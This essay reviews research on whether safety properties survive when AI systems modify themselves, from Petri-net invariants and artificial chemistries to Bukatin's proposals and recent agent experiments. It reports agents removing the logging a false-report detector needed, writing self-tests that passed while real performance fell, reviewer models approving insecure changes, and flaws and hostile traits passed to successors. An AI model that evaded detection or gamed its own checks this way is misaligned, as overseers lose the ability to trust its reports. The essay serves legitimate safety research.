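
Yuan (1995), in *S- and T-invariants in cyber net systems*, blamed this nonlinearity for the lack of any thorough study of such nets in the roughly 20 years since their invention. His paper, the only one Bukatin found on the subject, proposed a way to define and verify S-invariants, which are place invariants, and T-invariants. A T-invariant lists how many times each transition has to occur for the net to return to its starting state. The order of the transitions doesn't affect where an ordinary net ends up, but it can in a self-modifying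 net. For example, if *C* starts at 2, one transition moves *C* tokens and another adds 1 to *C*, then doing each once moves two tokens if the move comes first and three if the addition does. Yuan compared the role of S- and T-invariants to that of loop invariants in ordinary programs.

Bukatin's search missed at least one earlier work, Valk's *Extending S-invariants for Coloured and Selfmodifying Nets* (1994), which restated the theorem about place invariants for self-modifying nets. Valk also extended place invariants to sums of nonlinear functions for coloured nets, whose tokens carry data, partly to clarify how place invariants relate to Floyd's invariants for programs.

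The voucher example shows that a population can conserve a total while changing its rules, but only because every rule change includes the right compensation. If the agents could raise the rate without this compensation, each increase would create *A* extra hours of claims. Someone also has to know every possible transition beforehand, and a population of AI agents may invent new kinds of agents and interactions for which the net has no places or transitions.

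### Programs that make other programs

Artificial chemistries are simulations in which components produce new kinds of components. In the early 1990s, Walter Fontana and Leo Buss built one called AlChemy, short for "algorithmic chemistry", whose molecules are small programs written in the lambda calculus. In this mathematical language, every program can take another as input and produce a third as output.

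A run starts with a "soup" of perhaps 1,000 random programs. The simulation repeatedly picks two at random, applies one to the other and simplifies the result as far as possible. It adds the result to the soup and removes a random program, so the total stays the same. Some results can never be fully simplified, and no algorithm can always recognise these in advance, so the simulation stops after a set number of steps and discards any result it hasn't finished simplifying. The population continually rewrites its own membership, with no fixed rule separate from the programs, although no individual program edits itself.

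Fontana and Buss, in *What would be conserved if 'the tape were played twice'?* (1994), asked which features would reappear if such a process started over, and named three. First, programs emerge that copy themselves or each other. Second, if the experimenters prevent copying, self-maintaining organizations emerge instead. The members of such an organization produce one another, although none copies itself. Third, these organizations can combine into larger ones. *Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry* (2021) points out that each of the three appeared only after the experimenters intervened.

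Mathis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Organization in Computation & Chemistry*, reran the original code with modern computing power. In one run without copying, 1,000 random programs had given way to four after about 35,000 collisions, and every permitted collision between two of these produced one of the four. Larger organizations often kept a fairly steady number of different programs while the programs kept changing. In such cases, the group's ability to renew itself persisted, but a safety property that belonged to particular programs could have disappeared when they were replaced.

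Stable organizations turned out to be more common than Fontana and Buss had believed. In the original experiments with copying allowed, the simplest copier, a program that returns whatever it receives, usually took over. Mathis and colleagues found that some of these runs instead settled into organizations of tens or hundreds of different programs. One kept about 380 programs even though they added 100 random ones on five occasions. They also replaced part of each of 50 final populations with the simple copier. Even when they replaced 90% of the programs, the copier did not take over in most of the populations.

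Mathis and colleagues counted a population as a survivor if it still contained anything other than the copier, so survival by this measure is weak evidence of resilience. After large disturbances, the survivors often bore little resemblance to the original organizations. Changing only the random order in which programs met could move some organizations slowly towards a different stable state. Others returned almost exactly to their earlier membership after a disturbance.

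Combining organizations usually failed. Mathis and colleagues put two independently formed organizations into the same soup, 455 times in all, and measured how many programs the final population shared with each:

| Outcome | Share of pairings |
|---|---|
| Neither organization survived in recognisable form | about 68% |
| One survived and the other did not | about 27% |
| Both survived | about 5% |

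Each organization had maintained itself until it met the other, so its stability in isolation did little to predict how it would fare alongside another. This evidence comes from tiny programs that collide at random, whereas AI agents can negotiate and choose whom to deal with. Even within AlChemy, the results depend on how the random starting programs are generated. When Mathis and colleagues used a different method, with copying still forbidden, every soup they tried quickly collapsed into the simple copier, which other programs kept producing.

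A designer can also put tests into the soup. Vimal, Mathis and colleagues (2025), in *Prebiotic Functional Programs*, added programs that test whatever they meet. A tester produces copies of any program that passes, and otherwise produces a copy of itself. One target was a program that adds 1 to any number. When the initial soup contained more than 0.16% of this program and at least 10% testers, the program exceeded 20% of the population in half the runs. Without testers, it never did. Testers could also lead to addition programs in soups that started with none.

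However, the testers preserve whatever passes the tests. If a tester checks only 2 + 3, a program that always outputs 5 will pass. Vimal and colleagues call such programs "tricksters", and found that they can take over the soup when each success produces many copies. Varying the tests and rejecting programs that ignore their inputs both help, but no finite set of tests can establish that a program adds every pair of numbers correctly. The experimenters also had to add new testers every 100,000 collisions, because random removal kept depleting them. The population therefore did not maintain the selection pressure for addition on its own.

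### Which sets can last

Peter Dittrich and Pietro Speroni di Fenizio developed a general theory of such systems in *Chemical organization theory* (2005). The theory starts from a list of species, which may be molecules, programs or anything else that interacts, and a list of reactions among them. A set of species is closed if reactions among its members produce only members of the set. It is self-maintaining if all those reactions can run at rates that, taken together, do not reduce the amount of any member. An organization is a set that is both closed and self-maintaining.

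The second condition, self-maintenance, requires members to do more than produce each other. Suppose *a* turns into *b*, *b* turns into *a*, and both also decay. This set is closed but not self-maintaining, because conversion leaves the total unchanged while decay reduces it until both vanish.

Closure gives an exact invariant. If a population starts with only species from a closed set, no other species will ever appear, whatever the reaction rates, as long as nothing enters from outside. If developers could show that a set of agent types was closed and included no type that copies itself without permission, then no interaction among those agents could create an agent that does. If the set is also self-maintaining, the useful types may last too.

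Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio proved that in any steady state, the species present form an organization. If their reactions produced an absent species, its amount would be rising, and if they used up a species faster than they replaced it, its amount would be falling. Either way, the state would not be steady. The converse is false, because an organization may have no steady state at the actual reaction rates. Accordingly, Veloz and Bassi (2026) say in *Synergy and Complementarity* that organizations show which species can persist together.

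Another of Dittrich and Speroni di Fenizio's examples shows selection at work. Species *a* and *b* each copy themselves and decay, and *a* also destroys *b* when they meet. If *a* and *b* also stand for the amounts present, they change at these rates:

- *a* changes at rate *a* − *a*²
- *b* changes at rate *b* − *b*² − *ab*

On its own, *b* settles at an amount of 1, and the set containing only *b* is an organization. If a tiny amount of *a* enters, it grows until it also reaches 1. The rate of change of *b* is then −*b*², so *b* declines towards zero, even though it copies itself as well as before. Being an organization meant that *b*'s own reactions would not eliminate it, but adding *a* still could.

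Applying the theory to AI agents would require a list of everything that any combination of agents could produce. For programs in the lambda calculus, that list may be infinite, and some reactions never finish. Even with a complete, finite list, finding organizations may be hard. Veloz and Bassi note that checking whether a given set is an organization is manageable, but deciding whether a network contains any organization is NP-hard. Biologists have analysed a model of the bacterium *E. coli* with about 600 reactions by running the computation in parallel, but human metabolism has more than 8,000. In 438 biological networks, Veloz and Bassi found that the number of basic building blocks grows more slowly than the number of reactions. They expect this to make networks with thousands of reactions tractable, but they did not build an algorithm to analyse them.

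### Goals that an AI population has its own reasons to keep

Bukatin applies a similar idea to goals in *Exploring non-anthropocentric aspects of AI existential safety* (2023), which considers a population of superintelligent AI systems that repeatedly and drastically restructure themselves. He sees no reason why goals that people imposed from outside would survive this restructuring. The theorem about realistic agents gives one reason they might, since an agent may protect whatever goal it has, but the theorem applies to a perfect optimiser that can foresee the effects of each change, and it does not cover competition between lineages. Bukatin suggests looking for goals that the AI population would have its own reasons to keep, and from which human safety would follow.

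Bukatin's main candidate for a conserved property is the population's goal of not destroying itself. He expects superintelligent AI systems to make discoveries in physics as important as relativity and quantum mechanics, which could lead to technologies far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A careless experiment or a war might then destroy every AI system along with everything else. To prevent this, the population would have to balance freedom against control, decide which experiments are too risky and make sure ever more intelligent successors remain as careful. Bukatin thinks this goal has a good chance of lasting because all members have an interest in achieving it.

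But a shared interest may not be enough to restrain each member. Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems, each of which values its own survival at 1,000 units. Each can run an experiment that would gain it 1 unit but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying everyone. The experimenter's own expected loss is only 0.1 units, so it goes ahead. If all 1,000 systems reason this way, the chance of destruction is about 9.5%, and each system has an expected loss of about 95 units in exchange for a gain of 1. Selection would make this worse, because lineages that take such risks get ahead of cautious ones until the disaster happens. Bukatin acknowledges the difficulty and notes that people have had rather limited success with the same kind of problem.

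Even if the AI population did preserve its own existence as an invariant, it could still make the Earth uninhabitable for people. Bukatin gives the example of a permanent twofold change in atmospheric oxygen concentration. This would be catastrophic for people, but AI systems should be able to cope with it.

Bukatin therefore proposes a further goal of taking into account the interests of all sentient beings, meaning those with subjective experience. Suppose many members of the AI population are sentient and want to go on having good experiences. They could agree to protect only a privileged group that includes them, but the criteria for membership might change as the population evolves, and any member might one day be excluded. A rule that covers every sentient being minimises this risk. He argues that the rule is likely to last if sentient members keep enough influence, and that it would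 protect people too.

How well protecting everyone works as insurance depends on the resources it takes and the chance of being excluded without it. Suppose it takes 5% of a member's resources, while a narrower rule takes none but carries a 2% chance that the member is later excluded and loses everything. A member that cares only about its average outcome would choose the narrower rule, but would prefer to protect everyone if the chance of exclusion were 20%. The most powerful members probably have the least reason to fear exclusion, and they also have the most say in the rule.

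A rule that covered only sentient AI systems would protect them almost as well as one that covered all sentient beings. Bukatin could reply that a population willing to exclude people might later exclude some AI systems too. But the boundary of "all sentient beings" can also move because, as he admits, there is no good theory of which entities are sentient. He hopes that experiments joining brains to electronic systems will teach AI systems about human experience. Without something like that, later generations of AI systems might conclude that people are not sentient, or that our experiences hardly matter.

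The argument also depends on sentient members existing and keeping their influence. Bukatin says that we cannot assume they will exist or, without further argument, that the population would care about sentience at all. Nothing yet shows that sentient members would remain powerful. If systems without subjective experience were cheaper to run and multiplied 5% faster, sentient members that began as 99% of the population would make up only 43% after 100 generations and less than 1% after 200. They would then have lost the power to enforce their commitment to one another, even if it remained as strong as ever.

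In December 2024, Bukatin added a version that does not depend on sentience. Suppose much of the world's power belongs to individual agents that expect to exist for a very long time and have long-term goals. None of them can be sure how powerful it will be later relative to the others, so each has reason to support strong protection of individual rights. Such rights could protect people better than a rule that only takes their interests into account, because under that rule a small benefit to a trillion AI systems might outweigh the interests of all humans. But an AI system that fears becoming weak has little reason to fear becoming human, so it may support rights that only AI systems can hold. Bukatin also says that the future may not consist of lasting individuals.

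Other proposals that he cites would not rely on bargaining power. A 2012 proposal by András Kornai builds on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that any agent that acts for purposes must, to be consistent, grant the same basic rights to all other agents that do. If the argument is sound and AI systems act on it, even a completely secure AI population would have a reason to respect people. But the systems would have to keep acting on it through every rewrite of how they reason, and an agent that recognised that denying those rights was inconsistent might not care.

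Bukatin also says his approach does not cover the transition to superintelligence, which may be a particularly vulnerable period. A stable AI community with reasons to protect the weak would have to form first, and until then people would still depend on the safeguards they had imposed from outside.

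## What has been measured in AI systems that modify themselves?

Bukatin's stable AI community does not exist yet, so people depend on the safeguards they build into current systems. Experiments can test whether these safeguards survive a limited number of changes to a particular system. A single failure refutes an exact invariant, but passing every test does not prove that the invariant will hold under changes that were not tested.

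### How much of AI development is already self-modification?

A model that helps build its successor takes part in a self-modification, even if people do much of the work, but the modification rule then includes those people. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase by May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, while still passing a fixed set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But people still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust, and Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet" about full recursive self-improvement.

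METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete on their own, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure. According to Anthropic, the length of task that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, down from every seven months previously.

How much this speeds up AI development is less certain. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. One objection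 is that people still choose which problems to pursue, and that this work matters most. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from small steps of the kind Claude now carries out well.

So people at Anthropic still take part in each cycle. These figures measure only ability and output, and a model could keep or lose its honesty as it becomes more capable. If faster progress means more modifications each year, and each modification carries a fixed chance of losing a property, the cumulative chance of losing it grows faster.

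### From EURISKO to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving rules in a form that it could edit, so it could invent new rules and test them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats Schmidhuber's 1987 criticism that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user. The user interpreted the results and controlled the program's drift by removing rules that had moved in unproductive directions.

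The Self-Taught Optimizer (Zelikman et al., 2023) is the self-improving program that Bukatin described. It starts with a short program, called the improver, that asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code and keeps the one that scores highest. The improver then works on its own code, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The improver got better with GPT-4 but worse with GPT-3.5, so the procedure itself does not ensure that each version is at least as good as the last. The benefit is not uniform even with stronger models. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined how 114 studies of self-improving systems evaluated their results, and classed the comparison between the original and the self-improved improver as mixed.

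The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents instead of a single current version. At each step it picks an agent from the archive, has it diagnose its failures on a set of coding tasks, and lets it rewrite its own code to address them. The new agent joins the archive if it still works, and even a low-scoring agent may be picked later. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The system added agents to the archive without using either of the acceptance tests that Wang and colleagues later proposed.

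The same team also tried to use the system to stop agents from reporting that they had used tools when they had not, as they sometimes did. A hidden detector checked the agents' logs for these false reports. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that one new agent removed the logging that the detector needed, which improved the score without making the agent more honest.

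These experiments follow agents over many generations, but apart from the attempt to stop false reports, they measure only coding ability. That ability is not an invariant, since offspring often score lower than their parent. Each agent edits itself, so the part of the modification rule that writes new code can change, but the procedure for choosing parents stays fixed.

### Twenty cycles of drift

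In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure drift directly. They gave Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful question answering. After each answer, their software scored it and wrote a new prompt that asked for improvements and listed any constraints the answer had broken. Each task could run for up to 20 of these cycles.

Their Goal Drift Index compares each answer with the first one:

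drift = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in the distribution of answers + 0.21 × change in structure + 0.12 × change in vocabulary.

They learned the weights, and a warning threshold of 0.44, from a small trial in which people had labelled the answers that drifted. Measuring from the first answer is a sound choice, because it captures drift that builds up in small steps. The main results were:

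| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Of the 170 broken constraints, 91 were fabrications and 48 were cases of overconfidence. These violations peaked in the middle of the runs, so the model replaced some answers that met the constraints with answers that broke them. Avoiding fabrication was therefore not an invariant of this process, even though the prompts named each violation and asked the model to fix it. The perfect record in coding and mathematics was on constraints that software can check easily, such as valid syntax and a ban on certain imports.

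The drift index is a poor measure of goals. Correcting a false answer raises the index as much as corrupting a true one. The change in meaning is scored from 0 to 1 and can add at most 0.38 to the index, so even a complete reversal of meaning would stay below the threshold of 0.44 unless something else changed too. Average drift is also low partly because a run stops once the index passes the threshold.

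Sahoo and colleagues expected drift to be much higher without their safeguards, but did not test this. They also report the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%. Their total of 3,780 cycles works out to exactly 20 per task, although the stopping rule should have ended most runs after eight or nine.

*SAHOO* follows constraints through a chain of changes, not just a single update. But what the paper calls the improved model is the result of applying a new prompt, and each task has its own chain. The experiment is closer to redrafting an answer 20 times than to an agent rewriting itself, and the procedure that requests the changes stays the same throughout.

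### Safety decline in agents that learn from experience

Persistent changes to an agent can weaken its safety even if nobody attacks it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this misevolution, which they define as self-evolution that departs from what people intended and has undesirable or harmful results. They found it even in agents based on leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and others introduced security weaknesses when they made and reused tools.

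According to Pu and colleagues, the misevolution experiments covered changes to models, memories, tools and workflows, and also tested corrective measures. The results show that initial safe behavior is not an invariant of these kinds of self-modification. They do not establish how safety and ability change together after correction, because the experiments tested task performance and corrective measures in different set-ups.

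Pu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhao and others that isolated the effect of memory by varying what a GPT-4o web-browsing agent remembered while keeping its weights fixed. Memories of carrying out harmless tasks made the agent more likely to take unsafe actions. Memories of refusing requests made it less likely to take them, but also made it refuse more legitimate requests. Measuring only unsafe actions would have missed these additional refusals. The experiment added certain memories while keeping the procedure for using them fixed, so it tested one kind of update and not a lasting invariant.

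SEABench, a test of personal assistants, more directly examines whether properties survive. It runs assistants that adapt to their experience and otherwise similar assistants that do not through the same sequences of tasks. Some adaptations that helped with immediate tasks later led to safety or privacy failures. Because the comparison assistants did not change, the experimenters could trace those failures to the adaptations. SEABench actively searches for failures, so its results show that they can happen but not how often they would happen in ordinary use. The experimenters also tested a monitor that could have blocked some of the failures, but only on records of finished runs, so the test does not show how the assistants would have evolved with the monitor switched on.

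### A flaw that successors inherited

In 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a corrupted compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. It added the same corruption to every new compiler it compiled, so starting again from clean source code did not remove it. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether self-modifying coding agents can pass on a security flaw in a similar way.

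Roesner and Kohno used three agents: the Darwin Gödel Machine, its successor Hyperagents, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). All three rewrite their own tools or instructions but leave the weights of their language models unchanged. Each agent evolved on a small set of programming tasks that the researchers had altered to favor insecure code, while other lineages evolved on the original tasks. Each evolved agent then made three attempts at each of ten ordinary tasks, none of which called for insecure code.

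After four generations in SICA and five in Hyperagents, agents from the altered lineages put the flaw into all 30 answers. Agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine did the same after twelve generations with one of the three language models tested. Agents from lineages that evolved on unaltered tasks never did. The flaw also appeared in most answers to larger tasks in which the insecure step was incidental.

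The result depends on the agent's design. The Darwin Gödel Machine normally tells its agents to make general improvements and avoid task-specific changes, and it developed the flaw only after Roesner and Kohno rewrote that instruction. With the two other language models, even the rewritten version produced no insecure answers. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the flaw every time in SICA and Hyperagents, so a model's behavior in one harness did not predict its behavior in another.

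To see whether the flaw would last, they took one affected agent from each system and let it evolve further on four different sets of tasks. The table gives the number of insecure answers out of 30 afterwards:

| Tasks used for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same altered tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Unaltered tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general test of secure programming | 27 | 30 | 30 |
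| Tasks designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA kept a conditional version of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine built a safe tool but kept the old one and sometimes used it. The tailored tasks worked because their designers already knew what the flaw was.

This is the clearest measurement so far of a property persisting after its cause is gone, in this case a flaw. The unaltered tasks neither rewarded nor penalised the flaw, so there was no pressure to remove it. A safeguard that no test measures may persist for the same reason, until a change happens to remove it.

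The experiment follows systems through more than one update, but it is too small to establish an invariant. The three lineages went through about 19 generations on unaltered tasks. Even if each generation had an independent chance of about 15% of losing the flaw, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no loss.

SICA has a built-in safeguard, a committee of three language-model reviewers that examines every proposed change. The committee let the insecure instructions through, and in the runs with one model, all three reviewers explicitly endorsed them as a way to raise the score. Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer, instructed to veto anything insecure. In the first generation, it approved the harmful change on the grounds that strict security would make the agent fail its tests. In the second, it required a safer version, and the agent's answers were all safe after that.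 The reviewer's standard was the same both times, but the pressure to pass the tests affected how it applied the standard.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A successor can also inherit a trait from training data that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, made a language model favor owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list, then trained another copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the copy named the owl about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

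Harmful dispositions were passed on in the same way. The team trained one model to write insecure code, which also made it give hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. The model then wrote lists of numbers, and the team removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A copy trained on these lists gave hostile or dangerous answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a copy trained on lists from an ordinary model.

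The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a related result for models that start from the same weights and change only slightly. If one trains on the other's outputs, a small enough training step cannot move it away from the other, whatever the outputs are about. A model that trains its successor on its own outputs often meets this condition, since both usually descend from the same network. Checking the content of the data would then not be enough to prevent inheritance.

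Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that the transfer depends on a small number of places in the text where models with different traits would have written different things. Hiding these places during training mostly prevented the transfer, as did small changes such as rewording the prompts. Because the transfer is so easily disrupted, developers can't rely on it to preserve a good trait, just as they can't rely on a filter to remove a bad one.

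Both studies test only one update, from a teacher to a student. They do not show whether a trait would strengthen, stay the same or weaken if each student then taught the next.

### Successors, changing rules and safety on the same lineage

Pu and colleagues reviewed the literature up to late October 2026 and sorted the evidence by what it can support. Some studies assess a single update. Others follow changes as successors inherit and use them. A third group lets the system revise its modification rule and then examines the updates that the revised rule produces. Several of the longer experiments on capability appear in the survey:

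| System | What successors inherit | Length | Does it use a revised modification rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | code, prompts and tools | 15 self-edits | yes, but selection among versions is fixed |
| Agent Plasticity | tools, skills and notes | 20 or 40 rounds | no |
| MASS | workflows and weights | 2 cycles | yes, within a fixed outer loop |
| Hyperagents | code for doing tasks and for making changes | 100 iterations | yes |

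SICA's success rate on 50 software tasks rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. But these experiments were designed to test whether systems become more capable. Pu and colleagues looked closely at six systems that reuse a revised rule, including MASS, Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine. They found much more direct evidence about ability than about whether constraints on behavior survived or whether people could still intervene effectively. The poisoning of Hyperagents does not supply the missing evidence, because the documented change was to the instructions for doing tasks, not to the part that makes later changes.

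A few studies, including SEABench and ReSI, measure both safety and ability on the same lineage. ReSI starts with a language model and repeatedly adopts the candidate that gains most in safety, provided that it still helps with harmless requests and follows instructions about as well as the original. Four models went through one to three accepted rounds each, and their safety improved. This is encouraging evidence that a system can become safer without becoming less useful, but three rounds are very few, and the rule for accepting changes stayed the same.

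The results are less reassuring when systems do change their own standards. In one experiment that Pu and colleagues describe, an agent's skills evolved together with the measure used to grade them. After the experimenters removed the fixed reference points, the measure for one task, writing reports, passed almost everything, while a separate score for the agent's skills rose. In another study, agents wrote their own tests, which kept giving favorable results while performance on protected tests got worse. Both cases resemble the first section's example of an agent that loosens a test and then passes it.

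It is also unclear how many of the reported gains would recur in repeated runs. Of the 114 studies in the census by Chen and colleagues, 90 describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 22% of these repeated the whole process at least twice and tested the results independently of the scores used to select changes. An AI assistant did much of the classification for the census, and in a random sample that a person classified independently, the share was 14%. A property may survive a single run by luck, so several runs are needed to show that it generally survives.

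Only 26 of the 90 studies claim that the system became better at improving itself. Testing this requires giving the original and revised modification rules the same starting system and budget, since otherwise the revised rule may do better only because it starts with a better system. Four studies did this. One of them, MetaRSI, improved one copy of a system with the original rule and another copy with the revised rule. The original rule raised the score by 4.9 points, and the revised rule raised it by 7.2.

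The same design could test whether a revised rule preserves safety as well as the old one did. Pu and colleagues recommend following both copies through several further updates and checking every essential requirement at each scheduled version. A lineage would pass only if all the requirements held at every check, so one that leaked private data at the fifth version would fail even if the first and tenth versions leaked nothing.

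## Why is the subject hard to study?

Checking a requirement at every version assumes that the requirement means the same thing at the tenth version as at the first. "Never sends private data outside the company" probably does. A goal's meaning is more fragile, because the goal refers to things in the agent's model of the world, and the agent may replace that model as it learns.

### When the property stops making sense

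In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a set temperature. Its utility function calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, in which case the utility function has nothing from which to calculate the temperature. The agent still has the same goal but can no longer tell which outcomes satisfy it. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, after "ontology", an account of what the world contains.

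The theorem about realistic agents avoids the problem because its utility functions score moves and percepts, which keep their meaning whatever the agent believes about the world. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. Percepts only stand in for the changes designers care about, and an agent may manipulate whatever produces them, as with the delusion box.

He proposes translating the goal into the new model. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

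The translation is a map *φ* that gives, for each place in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each place in the old one. A second map *ψ* goes from the old model to the new. For each move, the agent can predict the result directly in the new model, using a table of probabilities *T*new. It can also translate its position with *φ*, predict the result with the old table *T*old, and translate back with *ψ*. De Blanc's program looks for maps that make the two predictions nearly agree:

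*T*new ≈ *ψ T*old *φ*.

The same must hold in the other direction, and the two models must predict nearly the same observations. The program starts with random maps and keeps adjusting them to reduce the mismatch. The table shows the best result from ten runs. Its last column shows the result of applying the same map to a different goal, standing in the second place from the left.

| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old one | Utility, if the goal is the right end | Utility, if the goal is the second place |
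|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates perfectly, partly because the agent can see when it is at the right end. With the other goal, the agent gives the middle place half credit, which the original goal never gave to anything. We cannot tell from the map whether the designers would have wanted that.

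De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models that have finitely many states and share the same moves and observations, and it needs too much computation for large models. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) addresses the more general question of when a concept is certain to have a counterpart in another model. It considers concepts that describe several parts of the world at once, such as the temperature of widely separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. Any one region determines the temperature, and once you know the temperature, the regions tell you nothing more about each other. Wentworth and Lorell proved that a concept with both features must have a counterpart in any model that makes the same predictions about those parts and fully explains how they are related. Concepts that lack either feature have no such guarantee.

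This is encouraging for de Blanc's first agent. But an agent usually changes its model because the new one makes better predictions, so the two models may disagree about the things the goal concerns. In the corridor, the old model predicts that three moves from the left end will reach the right end, and the new model predicts that they won't. Many concepts also lack the two features, and it is unclear whether "honest" or "harmful" has them.

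A test for a property may also become unreliable when a system changes. One way to test for honesty, for example, is to compare what a system's network represents as true with what the system tells people. If retraining reorganises these representations, the old test may measure something else.

### When the system changes the test

Even a property with a stable meaning needs a reliable test, and a self-modifying system may be able to rewrite its tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play Atari games, along with tests for those programs. The models could rewrite both over ten rounds, while a hidden evaluation measured how well the programs played.

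Seven models each worked on five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 of them played worse than random. On the game Seaquest, GPT-5.5's program got a perfect score on its own tests but no points in the game, where random play averages 68. In one run on Breakout, the program passed almost all its own tests throughout, while its true score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2.

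Under a rule that allowed only changes that made the tests stricter, four of the six models did worse on average on Breakout than with no rule. An agent can satisfy this rule by making its tests stricter on cases that rarely come up in the game. All six models improved under a hidden audit, which compared each new program with the current one and showed the agent only whether the change was accepted. But the audit once accepted a program that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the true score fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

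Guo and colleagues also proved a limit on any gate that uses only evidence the agent can see. Let *d* be the largest difference between how likely any particular observation is after a harmful change and after a harmless one. Then

chance of rejecting a harmless change + chance of accepting a harmful one ≥ 1 − *d*.

If *d* is 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 90%, so at least one is 45% or more. Outside evidence helps only if it makes harmful changes easier to distinguish from harmless ones. Chen and colleagues found that 14 of their 90 studies let the system change its own evaluator, and that eight of those reported no fixed outside reference.

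A fixed test can mislead too. Suppose a system tries 99 changes, none of which makes any difference, and adopts each one that scores higher than the current version. The scores vary only by luck. Counting the original version, the *k*th score is the highest so far with probability 1/*k*, so the system adopts on average

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

changes. If the luck follows a bell curve, the recorded score rises by about 2.5 standard deviations, although the system has not improved at all. Selection can hide a loss in the same way. If a gate rejects any version whose safety score falls, the versions that pass will include some that are less safe but had lucky scores.

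### Running the old and new rules side by side

Pu and colleagues propose two comparisons for systems that revise how they change themselves, one of which applies when a system has revised its test. Researchers freeze a set of candidate versions, score them with both the old and new tests, and compare the results with a protected reference test, which the system can neither edit nor learn from. Suppose the old test passes 40 of 100 candidates and the new one passes those plus 20 more. If 18 of the extra 20 also pass the reference test, the old test was too strict, but if only two do, the system has lowered its standard.

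The other comparison tests the modification rule as a whole and uses the same design as the MetaRSI experiment. One branch of a system continues under the old rule and another under the new. The branches must start with the same memory and other lasting state, and neither may revise its rule during the comparison. The successors of both branches are then evaluated on the same protected tests.

Watching a single lineage cannot replace this comparison. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one system gains 0.1 from its next modification and another gains 0.8, regardless of which rule either uses. If a lineage starts as the first system under the old rule and becomes the second under the new one, the new rule looks eight times as good, even though the rules are equally effective. When a system's state determines which rule it uses, more data from such lineages cannot separate the effect of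 the rule from the effect of the state.

The paired comparison also has limits. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that a revised rule may work only with the learner that developed alongside it, so a poor result from a different starting point does not show that the rule is bad. If the new rule depends on changes to the system's memory or interfaces, Pu and colleagues would test all these changes together, but then the result won't show which ones mattered.

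The reference must also stay secret from the agents. When Guo and colleagues revealed the audit scores to them, one model's average on Breakout dropped from 35.1 to 12.7, though its three runs varied widely.

Small differences in safety are also hard to detect. Suppose researchers run 200 pairs of branches, and private data leaks in four branches under the old rule and 12 under the new one. If the rules were equally safe, chance alone would split 16 leaks at least this unevenly about 8% of the time.

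### Rare failures in short lineages

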